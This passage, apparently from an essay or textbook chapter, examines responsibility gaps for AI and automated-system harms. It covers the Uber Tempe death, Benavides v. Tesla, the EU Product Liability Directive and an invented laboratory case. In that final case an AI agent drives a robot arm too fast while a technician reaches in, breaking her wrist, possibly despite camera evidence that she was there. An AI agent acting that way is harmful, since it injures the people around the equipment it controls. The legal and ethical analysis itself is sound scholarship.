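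Matthias predicts that nobody will meet the conditions for blame, while Elish predicts that people will blame the wrong person anyway. Both can be right about the same accident, because people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. When nobody deserves blame, scapegoating may even become more likely if the public wants a culprit and the only person it can see is the one at the controls.

### Several gaps, or none

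In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own actions to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient how software reached a diagnosis.
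- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, for example because a private contractor wrote the software that made it.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system do not regard preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. An insurance scheme could pay everyone a robot injures even if nobody explains the accidents or prevents new ones. Some gaps also have little to do with learning software. Cruise, for example, was slow to establish that its car had dragged a pedestrian largely because people failed to communicate with each other.

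Other philosophers accept the culpability gap but deny that it is a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can and distributed it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has established what reasonable precautions are for AI. Their reply is strongest for laboratory agents, which have no accepted safety standard, and weaker for a fenced factory robot, because engineers have detailed standards for the fence, the interlock and the stop.

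Others deny that the gap exists. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, rather than independently. The useful question is then which of those people bears most responsibility. On this view, a company that chooses where a robotaxi drives and how fast it may go cannot deny responsibility for an accident on the grounds that software was steering.

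Dividing responsibility among many people is still difficult. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter that also rejects the gap, distinguishes this difficulty from having nobody to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made it unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to determine how responsible each one was.

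Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that accidents involving AI leave many people responsible. He uses the case of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

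Kiener applies the same two conditions to an automated car. Its engineer wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and its owner fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. One foggy day, the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. The tyres cannot hold the road at the higher speed, and the car crashes. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Both people must answer to the victims, though perhaps neither deserves blame.

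Kiener can therefore be right without refuting Matthias, because the engineer and the owner may each owe an explanation while nobody deserves punishment. Much of the dispute depends on whether "responsible" means owing an explanation or deserving punishment. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the dispute to an older disagreement about how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude should matter. An explanation from everyone involved is worth having for someone with a broken wrist, but it won't pay for treatment.

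Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option would harm somebody, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a person the guilt. This argument applies only when harm is unavoidable, so it is a poor defence for an employer who could have fitted a safety guard.

### A duty of care for computer drivers

William Widen and Philip Koopman, who want driverless vehicles to enforce their own limits, also propose a rule for courts that avoids much of this debate. Under ordinary negligence law, a driver owes other road users reasonable care and must pay for harm caused by failing to take it. Widen and Koopman would hold a computer driver to the same duty. Because a computer has no money and cannot be sued, the manufacturer would be liable for its negligence, much as an employer is liable for a delivery driver's.

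Someone injured by a driverless car may now have to prove that the product was defective, which can require experts to examine its software and sensors. Under the proposal, the court would ask whether a careful human driver would have done what the car did. If a car ran a red light, the injured person would not need to find the mistake in the code. The manufacturer could not defend itself with the car's good average record, just as a person who runs a red light is not excused by twenty years of safe driving.

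In the Cruise crash, the company would be responsible for dragging the pedestrian no matter how its software had classified the collision, because a careful driver would have stopped to check.

Widen and Koopman argue that a person who shares the driving with a computer should not be blamed for computer mistakes that the person had no realistic chance to correct. This would not excuse a supervisor who ignored a clear warning with plenty of time to act.

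A human standard may be too lenient for a car whose sensors detect people in the dark. It is also harder to apply away from roads, because jurors know roughly how a careful driver behaves but not how a laboratory arm should move.

### The Uber death

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. A safety driver sat at the wheel. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

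The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Elish reports that the Volvo system would have been expected to stop the car in time. Uber also limited hard braking by its own software to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to act in an emergency. The software did not alert her when it determined that the car needed to brake hard.

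Police said the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers. Months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

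Matthias's theory fits this case poorly. Engineers may not have foreseen how the software would classify a woman pushing a bicycle, but people at Uber knew that they had disabled the automatic emergency braking and were relying on the driver instead. Elish's theory fits better, because the driver alone faced criminal punishment for an accident that other people's decisions had made more likely. She was not an innocent scapegoat, however, since she had some control and misused it.

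Widen and Koopman's rule would have shifted attention to how the car drove. A careful driver would probably have slowed for a person crossing ahead, so the company would have owed compensation whether or not the safety driver was also negligent. But the rule covers only civil claims, so it would not by itself have changed whom the prosecutors charged.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control speed but required the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car drove through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

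Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he admitted he had not been watching the road. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In effect, they accused Tesla of not enforcing its own limit on where the system should be used. Tesla had said it did not have the crash data, but an expert for the claimants recovered it from the car.

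On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was therefore

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, and an appeal court could still reach a different result.

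The jurors divided the blame between the driver, for looking away, and the manufacturer, for making that easier and more dangerous. An owner's position differs from a safety driver's, though, because Uber paid its driver to watch the road, while Tesla sold McGee a system that took over much of the driving. The jurors also used no formula to set the percentages of blame, and those percentages do not bind later juries.

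### Defective software under EU law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The 2024 directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Injured people can therefore get compensation in some cases where Matthias would find nobody to blame.

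Software now counts as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk, installs it in a machine or supplies it online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, it remains liable for later defects within its control, including those it introduces in an update. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just by saying that the machine learned the dangerous behaviour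 on its own.

The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving what happened inside complex software. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

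A further presumption applies when a case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The injured person then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

Under the directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. In the Florida verdict, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not property that people use only for work, so a laboratory cannot use it to claim for a ruined experiment.

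Claims based on carelessness still depend on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### A laboratory arm with the wrong limit

Suppose a German laboratory buys a robot arm in 2027, and an integrator connects it to other instruments (the case and its numbers are invented). The risk assessment limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second when a person might be within reach, but the driver, the software that checks commands to the arm, enforces a limit of 1,000.

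A scientist approves an overnight run by an AI agent. In the morning, as a technician reaches in to pick up a fallen tube, the agent commands the robot arm to move at 800 millimetres a second. The driver software works as designed and accepts the command because its speed limit was wrongly set at 1,000, and the arm breaks the technician's wrist.

The claims depend mainly on where the 1,000 came from and on what else should have stopped the arm.

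| Party | What would make the claim strong | Log entries that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument maker | It supplied the wrong limit, or the arm's own protective stop failed | Factory settings, and the signals the safety controller received just before the injury |
| Driver author | The limit file contained 250, but the driver misread it | The number in the file, the number the driver enforced, and the driver's version |
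| Integrator | It entered 1,000 at installation, or fitted no sensor to detect people | The first saved version of the file, who saved it, and the results of the installation tests |
| Laboratory | Its staff raised the limit later, or let people reach into a moving arm | Later changes to the file, records from the gate and locks, and earlier near misses |
| Approving scientist | The scientist saw the speed and knew that someone would be within reach | What the approval screen showed, how long it was open, and how many requests came before it |
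| Model developer | The agent had evidence that a person was there, or had proposed the wrong limit | The camera images and readings the agent received, its command, and any draft of the limit |

If the integrator typed the wrong number, the finished installation was probably defective, and the technician would not have to prove that the integrator was careless. She could also claim against the instrument maker if the arm's protective stop had failed. Either company might then have to pay her in full and recover part of the cost from the other.

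A driver with a conversion error is defective software, but the directive would exempt its author if he or she were a student who shared it free of charge. If the integrator had used the driver in a commercial installation, the technician could still claim against the integrator, who could have tested whether the arm stopped at 250.

Her claim against the laboratory would be handled differently, because statutory accident insurance in Germany pays for injuries at work. Employees usually cannot also sue their employer or a colleague unless that person caused the injury intentionally. The insurer can try to recover its costs if the employer or colleague was grossly negligent. A record of three earlier near misses with no change to the limit would help the insurer show gross negligence.

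The scientist is most likely to end up in the moral crumple zone, because their name is on the record approving the run. If the screen showed only "transfer 40 plates to the reader", the scientist had no chance to notice the speed. If it showed a speed of 800 beside the assessed maximum of 250, and the scientist approved it within a second, that looks more like carelessness. By Kiener's reasoning, the scientist owes the technician an explanation in either case, which is much less than owing her damages or losing a job.

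The model developer has a good defence if the agent knew only the limit and stayed within it. The defence is weaker if the agent received a clear image of the technician's hand and moved the arm anyway, because people may reasonably expect software that controls an arm to respond to such an image. The developer might reply that it never offered the agent as a safety device. The claim against the developer would be stronger if the agent had interviewed the staff, misunderstood an answer and written the wrong limit itself. Even then, the log should show whether a person checked the limit before the driver began to enforce it.

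Anyone who read the limit could have predicted that the arm might move at up to 1,000 millimetres a second, even if nobody could have predicted the exact command that broke the technician's wrist. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore hardly applies to this accident. The case would be harder if the limit had been 250, every sensor had worked, everyone had followed good practice, and the arm had still injured her in a way that no one had anticipated. She might then receive insurance payments although nobody deserved blame.

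All of this depends on logs that the technician does not control, and the companies could delete data she needs before she makes a claim. Under the directive, she has three years to claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. EU law lets companies delete some of these logs sooner than that. The laboratory should therefore copy the logs and the limit file on the day of the injury and give the copy to someone who has no stake in the result.
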